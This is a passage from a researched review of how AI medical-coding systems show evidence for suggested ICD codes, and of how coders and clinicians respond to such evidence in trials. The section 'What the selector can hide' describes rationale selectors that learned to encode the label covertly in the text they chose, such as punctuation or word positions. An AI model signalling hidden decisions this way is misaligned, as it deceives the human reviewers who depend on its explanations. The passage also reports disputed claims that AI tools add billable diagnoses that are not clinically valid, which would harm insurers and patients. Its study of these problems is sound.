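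On MDACE, the coders had not assigned 43 percent of the suggested codes, each of which came with its own span. Some such suggestions may be right. For an ACI note about a sprained wrist, the model added codes for striking an object and for playing a racquet sport, citing "hitting her arm on a pole" and "playing tennis" from the note as evidence. The benchmark lists only the sprain, but the researchers argue that the guidelines call for the other two codes as well. A coder who sees the spans could check such codes in seconds.

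### Evidence that the record doesn't contain

About 98.9 percent of the model's spans appeared word for word in the record. Most of the others contained small changes, such as "Macrosytosis" for "Macrocytosis", "Astha" for "Asthma", and "fell from a ladder" for "fall from ladder".

A coder would understand these, but software that searches the record for the exact span to highlight would find nothing. A looser search can be worse because it may highlight the wrong word. The model shortened "anemia" to "emia", and a search for those four letters would also match "hyperlipidemia" or "leukemia".

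One change affected the meaning. The record had "vtach/vfib arrest", which names two dangerous heart rhythms and a cardiac arrest, but the model returned "ventricular fibrillation". The coder would see a clear diagnosis of one rhythm, which is more definite than what the clinician wrote.

Even an exact copy doesn't show where in the record it came from. If "pneumonia" appears in an X-ray report that rules it out and again in the discharge diagnosis, the copied word matches both. In LLM-codex, GPT-4 returns a sentence number and the software looks up the text, so the location is clear and GPT-4 cannot reword the sentence. It can still pick the wrong sentence.

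### One assignment in five without evidence

Llama searched for evidence for 1,765,371 code assignments in MIMIC-IV while building its library. It found a span for 78.2 percent and returned "No Evidence Found" for 363,639, or 20.6 percent. The remaining outputs were unreadable. A span may be missing for any of several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Reason | Invented example | What a coder should do |
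|---|---|---|
| The code is wrong | The patient never smoked but has the code for former smoking | Remove the code |
| The evidence is in another note | Only a nursing note gives the stage of a pressure ulcer | Open that note |
| The search failed | The summary says "quit tobacco 2009" and Llama missed it | Search again |
| No single passage is enough | "Without complications" in the title of E11.9 | Review the whole record |

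The researchers emphasise missing notes, since the public data leave out some documents that the hospital's coders used. The unsupported assignments involve 1,635 of 16,156 different codes, which gives this explanation some support. If that figure counts every code with at least one failure, the failures are concentrated in about a tenth of the codes. This would happen if coders usually took those codes from the missing notes, whereas random coding errors would be more widely spread. But a search that consistently fails on certain codes would produce the same pattern.

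Failed searches probably account for part of the total. In the MIMIC-IV summaries that Li and colleagues' annotator read, only 8.2 percent of the codes lacked evidence. If that rate held across the dataset, Llama would have missed evidence for about 12 percent of all assignments. But the annotator accepted drugs and other indirect signs as evidence, while Llama had to find direct support, so Llama's stricter standard could explain much of the gap.

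*Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (2020) reports that software searching only the discharge diagnosis section of MIMIC-III summaries matched about 16 percent of the assigned codes, although 92 percent of the summaries had that section. The paper suggests several reasons, including unrecognised synonyms and abbreviations, too little detail in the section, and codes with little evidence behind them. It also found signs that coders had left out some common codes in up to 35 percent of cases.

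Suppose the software must always return a sentence. The hospital has given the patient in the invented record the code for former smoking, based on an admission form that the software never received. None of the four sentences mentions smoking. An attention model might give them raw scores of −4, −6, −5 and −5, all very low. Because the weights must add up to one, these scores become weights of 0.53, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.20, and the software returns "Known type 2 diabetes, on metformin" with more than half the weight. A language model that must also return a sentence might choose the same one, or it might write "former smoker". Checking that the output is an exact copy of text in the record would catch the made-up phrase but not the irrelevant sentence.

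With about 15 codes per record, a 20.6 percent rate would mean roughly three such sentences per patient. It would also harm training, because without the option to answer "No Evidence Found", Llama would have produced hundreds of thousands of pairs linking codes to unrelated text, and the smaller model would have learned from the most frequent of them.

The finished span-centric model has no way to report missing evidence. It writes a span before every code, and its MDACE training documents contain only codes for which coders had marked evidence. When the evidence is in another note, the best it can do is leave out the code. The extraction prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), a study of discharge summaries, does allow for missing evidence. It instructs the model to locate the evidence for each field, such as whether the patient had acute kidney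 injury, and to use a "not applicable" value if it can't fill the field from what it found. A coding system could show a similar value beside a code so that the coder knows to check the rest of the chart.

### Linking mentions, classifying sentences and checking rules

Other systems handle one part of this process. *Explainable ICD Coding via Entity Linking* (Barreiros, Coutinho and colleagues, 2025) treats coding as entity linking, or matching each mention of a condition to an entry in a list. The researchers fine-tuned BioMistral, a biomedical language model, to write the title of the right code for a mention. At each step, the software allows only words that continue a real ICD-10 title, so the model cannot produce a code that doesn't exist.

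One version received a single mention with the text around it and chose the exact code for 63 percent of mentions in CodiEsp and 65 percent in MDACE. Another processed the whole document at once and scored 67 and 57 percent. BioMistral, with ten examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, scored only 6 and 10 percent. Human coders had already marked the mentions used in these tests, so the scores measure only how well the model assigns a code to correct evidence. Barreiros and colleagues acknowledge that in practice coders receive unmarked records, and other software would have to find the mentions.

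The system in *Using LLMs for Multilingual Clinical Entity Linking to ICD-10* (2025) also starts from given mentions. It looks up each mention in a dictionary and returns the code if exactly one matches. The language model GPT-4 handles the mentions that the dictionary can't resolve. When the code comes from the dictionary, the mention is a complete explanation, because no other text affects the result. But this also means that "pneumonia" gets the same code even when the sentence says the patient doesn't have it.

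Finding the evidence is difficult too. In *Evidence Extraction for Automated Medical Coding* (2025), Jiang, Khan and colleagues divided the MDACE documents into 74,333 sentences, 6,192 of which contained marked evidence, and trained models to recognise the evidence sentences. The best model found 69.5 percent of them, and 53.5 percent of the sentences it picked were correct. GPT-3.5, without further training, found 66 percent, and 25 percent of its picks were correct.

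A coding model given only the sentences that the best classifier picked would process about 11 percent of the text but miss about 1,900 of the evidence sentences. Some of the codes those sentences support would also have evidence elsewhere in the record. Later steps could not recover the others, which is why Jiang and colleagues consider recall more important than precision here.

Picking the right sentence also doesn't guarantee the right code. GPT-3.5 correctly picked a line of medical history that included "CAROTID STENOSIS left 60-69%, rt 50", which describes narrowed arteries on both sides of the neck. It then chose the code for an unspecified side, while the coders had chosen the code for both sides. A coder who saw the sentence could correct the code at once.

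In KREL, Chen and colleagues first have GPT-4o extract conditions with their evidence and rewrite them in ICD terms, so "CKD stage 3b" becomes "Chronic kidney disease stage 3b". A search then finds about 467 possible codes per note, a ranking model cuts them to 49, and GPT-4o selects about 10 with the help of coding rules. Over these steps, precision rises from 0.01 to 0.48, while recall falls from 0.73 to 0.53.

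For the final choice, GPT-4o also receives hints taken from the ICD-10-CM rules. For D63.1, anaemia in chronic kidney disease, the hint is to code the kidney disease first. Only 30 of the 541 correct assignments in the MDACE test depended on such rules. KREL got 20 of them right, while a vote among several GPT-4o answers got 6. A single key sentence can fall short when the rules require a combination code for two conditions, because the evidence may be in two distant passages, neither of which justifies the code alone.

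### Whether the design guarantees faithfulness

The claim that evidence-first designs are faithful comes from earlier work on text classification. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) introduced a model with a selector that picks a few words and a classifier that makes its prediction from those words alone. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Pinter and colleagues trained the two parts separately. Their system, FRESH, uses importance scores from an ordinary model to train an extractor that picks snippets, then trains a new classifier on only those snippets. They call the result faithful by construction, however complicated the classifier is.

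*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) uses the term "certification of exclusion" for the guarantee that text the selector leaves out cannot contribute to the classifier's prediction. This is an advantage over attention and gradients because no one has to run a deletion test to establish it. But the guarantee applies only when the classifier receives only the selected text, and few of the coding systems meet that condition.

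| System | What the last step reads |
|---|---|
| LLM-codex | Single sentences and the code's title |
| Span-centric learning | The whole record and the evidence written so far |
| KREL | The whole record, the evidence, possible codes and rules |
| Entity linking, one mention at a time | The mention and the text around it |

The span-centric model estimates p(code | evidence, record), whereas the guarantee requires p(code | evidence). For example, the model could write "type 2 diabetes" as evidence and then assign E11.65, type 2 diabetes with hyperglycaemia, because it has also read a high glucose value elsewhere in the note. The coder would see the evidence for diabetes but not the glucose value that led the model to add hyperglycaemia. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* prompts the model to use only the evidence it has located, but the model still receives the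 whole summary, and an instruction can't ensure that it ignores the rest.

The span-centric model would be easy to test for this because it is already trained to code spans on their own. A developer could give it each returned span without the rest of the record and check whether it assigns the same code. In the example, it would probably assign E11.9, which would show that the original code depended on something outside the span. The published results don't include this test.

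LLM-codex comes closer to meeting the condition because the verifier bases each score on one sentence. But the verifier considers only codes that GPT-4 proposed after reading the record. For the invented patient, GPT-4 might propose E11.9 because of "Insulin started", and the verifier might then approve the code based on the metformin sentence. That sentence would have produced the final score, but it wouldn't show why GPT-4 proposed the code.

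*Less is More* (Douglas, Gan and colleagues, 2025) restricts the classifier's input more thoroughly. Its software extracts conditions, procedures, drugs and other relevant phrases, discards those that the note negates, and labels family history. The coding model receives only the remaining phrases and the section headings. A negated pneumonia should therefore not reach the model, although the filter makes some mistakes. The filtering cuts the typical summary from 1,627 words to 353 and lowers the micro-F1 only from 59.6 to 58.8.

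The guarantee covers those 353 words as a whole. To show evidence for a single code, Douglas and colleagues still need AttInGrad to pick out phrases, and they say their method doesn't directly address faithfulness. They also examined the evidence for 200 wrong suggestions, a check that most studies leave out. In 45 percent of these cases, the evidence was relevant and covered the code's full description. Some of those codes may have been correct ones that the hospital missed, but a coder would find the rest hard to reject from the evidence alone.

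### What the selector can hide

Even when the classifier sees only one sentence, readers can't tell why the selector chose it. The selector has read the whole record and may have already decided on the code. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) illustrates this with a selector that returns the first word of a text if its own prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The classifier then only has to count the words, so its prediction depends entirely on the rationale even though those words don't explain the reason for it.

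Such a signal needs very little text. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that the choice of a single feature can identify the class if the input determines the class with certainty and there are at least as many features as classes. A discharge summary of 1,500 words has too few positions for one highlighted word to identify each of the 70,000 codes in ICD-10-CM, but it has more than 1.1 million pairs of positions. In principle, the positions of two highlighted words could therefore identify any code, whatever the words were.

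In experiments, selectors have learned to signal the label through the text they pick. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) trained the 2016 design on beer reviews, strictly limiting how much text the selector could pick. The selector tended to pick colour words such as "yellow", and it can use some colours to mean a good review and others to mean a bad one. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) describes a case in which the selector also received the prediction of a classifier that had read the full text. That selector learned to return a full stop for positive examples and a comma for negative ones. The same could happen in coding systems that propose a code before looking for its evidence.

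A coder would notice a comma selected as evidence, but a signal made of relevant text would be harder to spot. Suppose a selector predicts pneumonia from the antibiotics on a patient's drug list, but returns the word "Pneumonia" from a report about an earlier illness. The classifier suggests the code from that word alone, so the sufficiency score is perfect. The coder sees a plausible reason for the code, but not the antibiotics the selector used.

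Signals of this kind develop most easily when the selector and classifier train together. In LLM-codex, GPT-4 did not adapt to the verifier, so the two could not develop a shared signal, though the verifier could still learn patterns in which sentences GPT-4 chose. The span-centric model writes both the evidence and the code, but it was trained partly on passages that coders had marked, which makes it less likely to pick meaningless text. None of these coding papers tests for signalling. A test could give the selected passages to a human coder, or to a classifier that had never trained with the selector, and compare the resulting codes with the original classifier's. If the original classifier does much better, it may be using something other than the passages' meaning.

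*This Reads Like That* (2023) summarises a proposal by Jacovi and Goldberg to change the order again. The model first predicts from the full text, and the software then adds passages to the rationale until the rationale alone gives the same prediction. The selector no longer has to pass on a hidden decision, because the prediction is already known. For E11.9 in the invented record, the metformin sentence alone could be enough. "Insulin started" could also be enough if the model had learned to treat insulin as a sign of diabetes, and the coder would then see what was wrong with the suggestion.

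## What happened when coders worked with AI suggestions

Scores for codes and highlights don't show how coders use them. One recent study timed coders with and without suggested codes. Two hospitals compared software with their own coders, and one gave its coders highlighted terms.

### The Easy-ICD trial

Researchers at the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research built Easy-ICD, a tool that suggests ICD-10 codes for Swedish discharge summaries. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial of the tool in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*. They invited more than 100 coders in Norway and Sweden, of whom 17 enrolled and 15 provided complete data. Eleven of those 15 had more than five years' experience.

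Each participant coded 20 summaries from a gastroenterology department in one online session. The first ten averaged 307 words and the other ten averaged 166. Even the longer ones were far shorter than a typical MIMIC summary. Nine participants coded the longer summaries by hand and the shorter ones with Easy-ICD, and the other six did the reverse.

Both versions of the screen had the same layout, but the Easy-ICD version added five to seven suggested codes. Up to five came from a language model and up to two from a component based on fuzzy logic. Participants could choose one or more of the codes or, according to the preprint by Chomutare and colleagues, none. The language model covered only 415 codes, all for digestive diseases. The paper doesn't mention any highlighted passages.

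| Outcome | Without Easy-ICD | With Easy-ICD | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time, longer notes | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds | below 0.001 |
| Median time, shorter notes | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds | 0.25 |
| Correctly coded, longer notes | 56 of 90 (62.2%) | 40 of 60 (66.7%) | 0.50 |
| Correctly coded, shorter notes | 36 of 60 (60%) | 63 of 90 (70%) | 0.17 |

Chomutare and colleagues estimated that the tool saved a median of 123 seconds, or 46 percent, on the longer notes (95 percent confidence interval: 81 to 164 seconds). The gap between the two medians in the table is larger, presumably because the statistical test compares every time in one group with every time in the other. On the shorter notes, participants took slightly longer with the tool, but the difference was not significant.

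Accuracy was higher with Easy-ICD on both sets of notes, but neither difference was significant. For the longer notes, the confidence interval runs from 11 percentage points worse to nearly 20 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy. The reference codes came from one senior Swedish coder, who could discuss difficult cases with a Norwegian colleague.

The difference in time saved between longer and shorter notes may partly reflect who was in each group. Six of the nine participants who coded the longer notes by hand were Norwegian, compared with one of the six who used the tool on them. All the notes were in Swedish, which Norwegians can usually read, though perhaps more slowly. If the mostly Norwegian group was slower throughout, the trial would overstate the time saved on longer notes and hide a saving on shorter ones. The four medians would be consistent with the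 tool saving 27 percent of coding time on every note if the mostly Norwegian group always took about 1.6 times as long as the other group.

Chomutare and colleagues analysed the 300 coded notes as separate observations, although only 15 people had produced them. They acknowledge that this raises the risk of a false positive. They also cite an earlier Taiwanese study with a different pattern, in which a coding tool barely changed how long coders took but raised their median F1 from 0.832 to 0.922.

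The trial compared coding with and without suggested codes, so it cannot isolate the effect of showing evidence. Even if the Easy-ICD screen had highlighted text, the result would have combined the effect of the highlighting with that of the suggestions. Choosing from a short list is quicker than looking up a code, and this alone could account for the time saved.

The software recorded whether participants accepted, modified or ignored each suggestion, but the paper doesn't report how often they accepted a wrong one or how accurate the tool was on the 20 notes. Without those figures, the 66.7 percent could mean that participants corrected many of the tool's errors or that they copied most of them.

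### Highlights in Kaohsiung, extra diagnoses in Liège

In January 2023, Kaohsiung Medical University Chung-Ho Memorial Hospital in Taiwan gave its coders a system that lists suggested codes with the model's confidence in each. A button opens a separate view of the discharge summary, where the software highlights key terms using attention weights. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared two models for this system, GPT-2 and HAN, in *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases*. GPT-2 is an early language model, which they trained further on the hospital's records. HAN is the older attention network that highlights the same text for every code.

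The evaluation covered 2,632 discharges from February to April 2023. A senior coder, also one of the paper's authors, re-examined the records and judged the main diagnosis correct in 76 percent of cases for GPT-2 and 66 percent for HAN. GPT-2's complete list of codes matched the coders' in only 435 cases, or 16.5 percent. Dai and colleagues excluded 5,583 discharges with incomplete electronic records, so the system might do worse in everyday use.

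These results measure how well the models agree with coders, but not whether coders work better with the system. The system saved users' selections and the times of their actions, but Dai and colleagues leave coding time and workflow to future research. They report that the system helped detect coders' errors in 50 cases (1.9 percent), but they don't say whether the highlights contributed or how many wrong suggestions coders accepted.

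One of the system's errors shows why highlights would need testing. The discharge diagnosis included "Heart failure", and the system suggested the unspecified code, I50.9. But the admission history described "chronic systolic heart failure", which required a more specific code. Highlighting the discharge diagnosis would have made I50.9 look well supported, and the coder would have needed the admission history to correct it.

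Liège's university hospital in Belgium compared its coders with a commercial system, Solventum 360, on 18,515 stays from 2025. *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, a conference poster by Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo, reports that the two sets of codes led to the same diagnosis-related group (DRG) in 10,312 stays, or 56 percent. DRGs combine similar hospital stays for payment, and Belgian hospital funding depends on the DRG and a severity level.

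The researchers then selected 2,563 stays for which the software's codes gave a higher severity level. Twenty-five professional coders checked whether the diagnoses were real or made up by the software. The poster says that many were clinically valid but doesn't give a number. It estimates that the additional diagnoses would raise the bed capacity justified by the hospital's patients by 15 percent, or 7.67 beds.

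Without the number, "many" could mean most of the added diagnoses or a small share of them. The selection also favoured findings that would increase the hospital's funding. The coders did not review stays for which the software gave a lower severity level, so the study provides little evidence about diagnoses that the software missed or that the hospital had coded without good reason. The poster doesn't mention whether the software showed the coders any evidence. It recommends combining software with human review, which is sensible if the software invents some diagnoses and coders miss others, but the study did not test different ways of combining them.

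### A true quotation can support a doubtful payment

US hospitals also receive most of their inpatient payments through diagnosis-related groups (DRGs). One extra code for a secondary diagnosis can move a stay into a higher-paying group if the diagnosis counts as a complication or comorbidity, an additional illness that normally makes care more expensive.

A US coder can assign a code based on the provider's statement alone, but the insurer may still ask whether the patient had the condition. A diagnosis is documented if the provider wrote it in the record, and clinically valid if the patient's findings meet accepted criteria for it.

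Suppose the creatinine in the invented record had risen only from 0.9 to 1.1 mg/dL, but the provider wrote "acute kidney injury". A system suggests N17.9 and quotes those words as justification. The quotation is exact and supports the code, and a coder marking evidence would probably choose the same phrase. But an increase of 0.2 mg/dL, to about 1.2 times the earlier value, is below both KDIGO creatinine thresholds. Unless the patient's urine output was low enough to meet the KDIGO criteria, the diagnosis is documented but not clinically valid.

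The key sentence doesn't show this because the creatinine values are elsewhere in the record. Software could display those values beside the diagnosis, as Shin and Hwang's software does when it flags a claim.

Software can also help create the sentence that a coding system later quotes. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, by Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), describes ambient listening tools, which turn conversations between clinicians and patients into longer notes. Coding software then scans these notes for billable diagnoses. If a clinician signs a draft note without noticing a doubtful diagnosis, the coding software can quote it word for word. Software could also find a slightly abnormal laboratory value and prompt a query to the provider, whose answer would supply the sentence needed to justify a code.

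### The dispute over $942 million

Insurers argue that AI is raising their costs by adding such diagnoses. In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, published an analysis of its members' inpatient claims. According to the Reuters report *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026), more intensive coding added $942 million to costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary conditions accounted for $653 million of this.

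Among patients having major bowel surgery, codes for partial intestinal blockage rose 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and codes for excess acid in the body rose 33 percent. The association says anaemia diagnoses also increased but blood transfusions did not, and concludes that AI is finding more billable conditions in patients who are no sicker.

Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the association's release as saying that these secondary diagnoses may come from single laboratory values, which makes them easy for AI to detect. But claims contain codes and charges, not clinicians' notes or the software's suggestions, so they can't show whether a provider documented the diagnosis, whether it was clinically valid, or whether AI suggested it.

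The insurers have a financial interest in the answer because they pay less when hospitals report fewer complications. Even so, Luke Chalker, who leads data science at their association, told CNBC that several factors contribute to the increase. Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, accepted that some of the increase may be correct coding but considered AI-enabled upcoding (billing for more serious conditions than the patient had) more likely, according to Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*.

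Hospitals reject the analysis. The American Hospital Association told CNBC that the analysis "lacks the context needed" to assess the tools' effects. It also said that patients are older and more complex, and that AI helps providers record their conditions properly. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August, had already called similar claims unsubstantiated. Companies that sell coding tools say they are correcting years of under-documentation, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*.

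Better documentation could explain a 55 percent rise in one complication in under three years, but an ageing population could hardly do so. Better documentation would also leave treatment unchanged if doctors had already been treating these conditions without recording them fully. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University quoted by Bot Mutiny, says that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals had previously missed, while others raise the payment without affecting the patient's care.

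In the insurers' earlier study, Wennberg and colleagues examined claims for anaemia after childbirth, using the code for acute anaemia from blood loss, D62. They put hospitals in one group if the share of maternity stays with this code had grown by more than 30 percent, and the rest in another.

| Hospitals | Stays with the anaemia code, 2022 to 2025 | Stays with a transfusion, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
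| Fast growth in the code | 4.0% to 12.3% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% to 8.2% | 1.1% to 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals started well below the others, so some of the increase may have corrected earlier under-coding. Catching up to them would explain a rise to about 8 percent, but not to 12.3 percent. Transfusions are also an incomplete measure of treatment because doctors can treat milder anaemia with iron.

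One Blue Cross plan audited maternity records at a hospital system where use of the code had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity stays. Fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the clinical criteria for anaemia after childbirth. This is more direct evidence of invalid diagnoses than the claims data provide. But the insurer used its own obstetrician and chose a hospital system that was an extreme case, and the study doesn't report how many records the audit covered. It also doesn't establish that AI suggested the codes, or how often a provider had written the diagnosis in the record.

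Wennberg and colleagues note that federal auditors found a shift towards higher-severity billing between 2014 and 2019, before hospitals widely used generative AI. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association and some of its members own Blue Health Intelligence, the firm behind the study (BenefitsPRO, 2026).

The hospitals also accuse insurers of upcoding. Private insurers that run Medicare plans receive more money for sicker members. HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general, audited diagnoses that Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama had submitted, and found that the medical records did not support the codes for 247 of 271 sampled enrollee-years. The auditors chose diagnoses at high risk of miscoding, so this isn't the insurer's overall error rate. Requiring a quote from the record might have exposed many of these codes, because the support was missing. It would not expose a diagnosis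 that a provider had documented but that the patient's findings did not justify.

### How to test the key sentence itself

To measure what a key sentence contributes, researchers would need to show coders the same suggested codes with and without it. The Easy-ICD, Kaohsiung and Liège studies did not make this comparison. Some experiments on clinicians' diagnoses have compared predictions with and without explanations, but coders have a different task, which is to judge what the record allows them to report.

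A trial could use three screens: the record alone, the record with suggested codes, and the record with the same codes plus a key sentence for each. Every coder would use all three screens, on different records. The researchers would rotate the records so that each one appeared equally often on each screen. This design would keep a difference between groups from looking like an effect of the tool, as it could in Easy-ICD.

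The suggestions should include planted wrong codes, with different kinds of evidence. The examples below use invented records.

| Suggested code | Key sentence | Information elsewhere in the record | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | "No evidence of pneumonia." | None needed | Reject the code |
| Pneumonia | "Pneumonia, starting antibiotics." | A later note rules it out | Reject the code |
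| Long-term use of insulin | "Insulin started." | Staff stopped it before discharge | Reject the code |
| Acute kidney failure | "Acute kidney injury." | Creatinine rose only from 0.9 to 1.1 | Flag the diagnosis for clinical review |

The kidney example needs to be scored separately because the code follows from the provider's statement. A coder who accepts the code has followed the US coding rules, even if an insurer would later reject the diagnosis. The pneumonia and insulin examples test over-reliance if coders can open the full record and find the information that contradicts the code.

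An overall average could hide opposite effects of showing coders the key sentences. Suppose coders see 50 wrong codes whose key sentences contradict them and 50 whose key sentences seem to support them. Without the sentences, they accept 15 from each set. With the sentences, they accept 5 of the contradicted codes and 25 of the apparently supported ones. The total is 30 both times, although the sentences reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

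A fourth screen could show a random sentence from the record with each code. If coders accepted more wrong codes with random sentences than with none, the mere presence of a sentence would be making them less careful.

The trial should also record how often coders reject correct suggestions, whether they find codes the software missed, and how long they take. Time alone would be misleading because coders can work faster by checking less. Before the trial, independent coders should use the complete chart to agree on each record's correct codes, because some apparent errors may be diagnoses that the hospital missed.

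If key sentences reduced the share of wrong suggestions that coders accept from 30 to 20 percent, such a trial would need about 290 wrong suggestions per screen, by a standard calculation, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Fifteen coders with 20 records each, as in Easy-ICD, would provide enough for two screens if every record contained two wrong suggestions. In practice, the trial would need more coders and records, because decisions by the same coder, or about the same record, tend to be similar.

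## Whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions

In experiments on clinicians' diagnoses, the effect of an explanation depended largely on whether the prediction was right. Judging the results therefore requires measuring that effect separately for right and wrong predictions.

### Agreement is not the same as good decisions

In the invented figures below, a system suggests 100 codes, of which 70 are correct. A right decision means accepting a correct code or rejecting a wrong one.

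| What the coders do | Correct codes accepted (of 70) | Wrong codes accepted (of 30) | All codes accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review codes without evidence | 56 | 12 | 68 | 74 |
| Review codes with a convincing sentence for each | 65 | 21 | 86 | 74 |
| Review codes with sentences that expose errors | 65 | 5 | 70 | 90 |
| Accept seven in ten at random | 49 | 21 | 70 | 58 |

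With the convincing sentences, the coders accept 86 codes instead of 68. They accept nine more correct codes and nine more wrong ones, so they make no more right decisions than before. The share of wrong codes they accept, the usual measure of over-reliance, rises from 40 to 70 percent. A vendor could still advertise the higher acceptance as greater trust in the system.

An acceptance rate that matches the system's accuracy doesn't show good judgement, because coders could reach the same rate by accepting codes at random. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants checked AI-generated answers, 70 percent of which were correct. The researchers expected well-judged acceptance to be around 70 percent, but they dealt with the problem of random acceptance by also measuring accuracy on the incorrect answers alone.

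Some people would also have made the same mistake without the software, so a trial needs decisions made without it too.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contradictory information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The drop was smaller for very experienced readers, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

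### The trial with biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a biased model. Their 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

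Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians nine cases. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, clinicians first saw two cases without AI to establish a baseline, then six with AI predictions, and then one with a clinical consultation. Three of the six predictions came from standard models and three from models that Jabbour and colleagues had deliberately biased. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive an explanation with each prediction and 231 to receive the prediction alone.

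Without AI, accuracy was 73.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 68.3 to 77.8).

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

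With the biased models, explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left these clinicians about four points below their accuracy without AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-rays to show which areas had most influenced the prediction. The model's heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Sarah Jabbour explains that clinicians have to understand both the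 heat map and what it is meant to show.

### From heat maps to sentences

The trial is most relevant to highlights that look out of place, such as "calcium" for neutropenia in the HLAN example. Clinicians in the trial also saw explanations that looked out of place, and this did not reliably help them. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that coders will reject a code just because its attention or gradient highlight is irrelevant. Coders may think the model has found something they don't understand.

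Sentences have an advantage, though, because a coder can compare their meaning with the code. Anyone who reads "No evidence of pneumonia" beside a pneumonia code can see the contradiction, but a bright patch over a bone on an X-ray could mean several things. Coders can also settle many doubts by reading more of the record, while a clinician may still be unsure after studying the same X-ray for longer.

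This advantage disappears when the sentence seems to support the wrong code. Anyone who could interpret the biased models' heat maps could see the fault. But a sentence found by a separate language model can hide a fault, as in the earlier example where "type 2 diabetes" came from the family history. Jabbour and colleagues did not test convincing but misleading explanations, which could do more harm than heat maps that highlight the wrong area.

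*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps. In the experiment, 85 healthcare practitioners analysed chest X-rays with AI advice that was explained by a heat map, a written account, or both. The written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heat map reduced it. The usefulness of an explanation also depended on how much correct information it contained and whether this matched the correctness of the advice, so explanations help most when wrong advice comes with a visibly poor explanation.

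The software in that study wrote its own explanations, whereas a key sentence is quoted from the patient's record. Practitioners could check the explanations only against the X-ray. A coder can check a key sentence by finding it in the record, but this confirms only that somebody wrote it.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to the explanations' effect. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that clinicians generally rated heat maps and similar highlights favourably in questionnaires. The more rigorous studies it covers had less favourable results. In one, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and 88.5 percent with predictions and heat maps. When the explanation led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31 percent of the time.

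### Experiments with highlighted text

The closest test of highlighted text concerns answers to general questions. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlights the facts from the question that support its answer. Users judged whether each answer was correct, seeing either 120 answers with highlights or 120 with the highlighting tags removed.

Users who saw highlights needed about 47 seconds per answer, nearly 25 percent less than users who didn't. They also judged correct answers more accurately, at 84.5 percent compared with 78.8 percent. But they judged only 54.8 percent of incorrect answers accurately, which is little better than chance and worse than users without highlights. Like the convincing sentences in the invented table, the highlights made answers look correct whether or not they were.

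The researchers estimate that highlights would still improve accuracy overall on real datasets, because language models are right more often than wrong. That reasoning is less reassuring for medical coding, where about a third of PLM-ICD's suggestions in one test and more than half of KREL's counted as wrong.

The highlighted facts came from short questions that users could read in full. A coder can skip much more of a 1,500-word discharge summary, so highlights could save more time but also lead to more missed errors. *HoT* also cites Ramírez and colleagues, who found that good highlights helped people classify texts with less time and effort, while poor ones made them less accurate.

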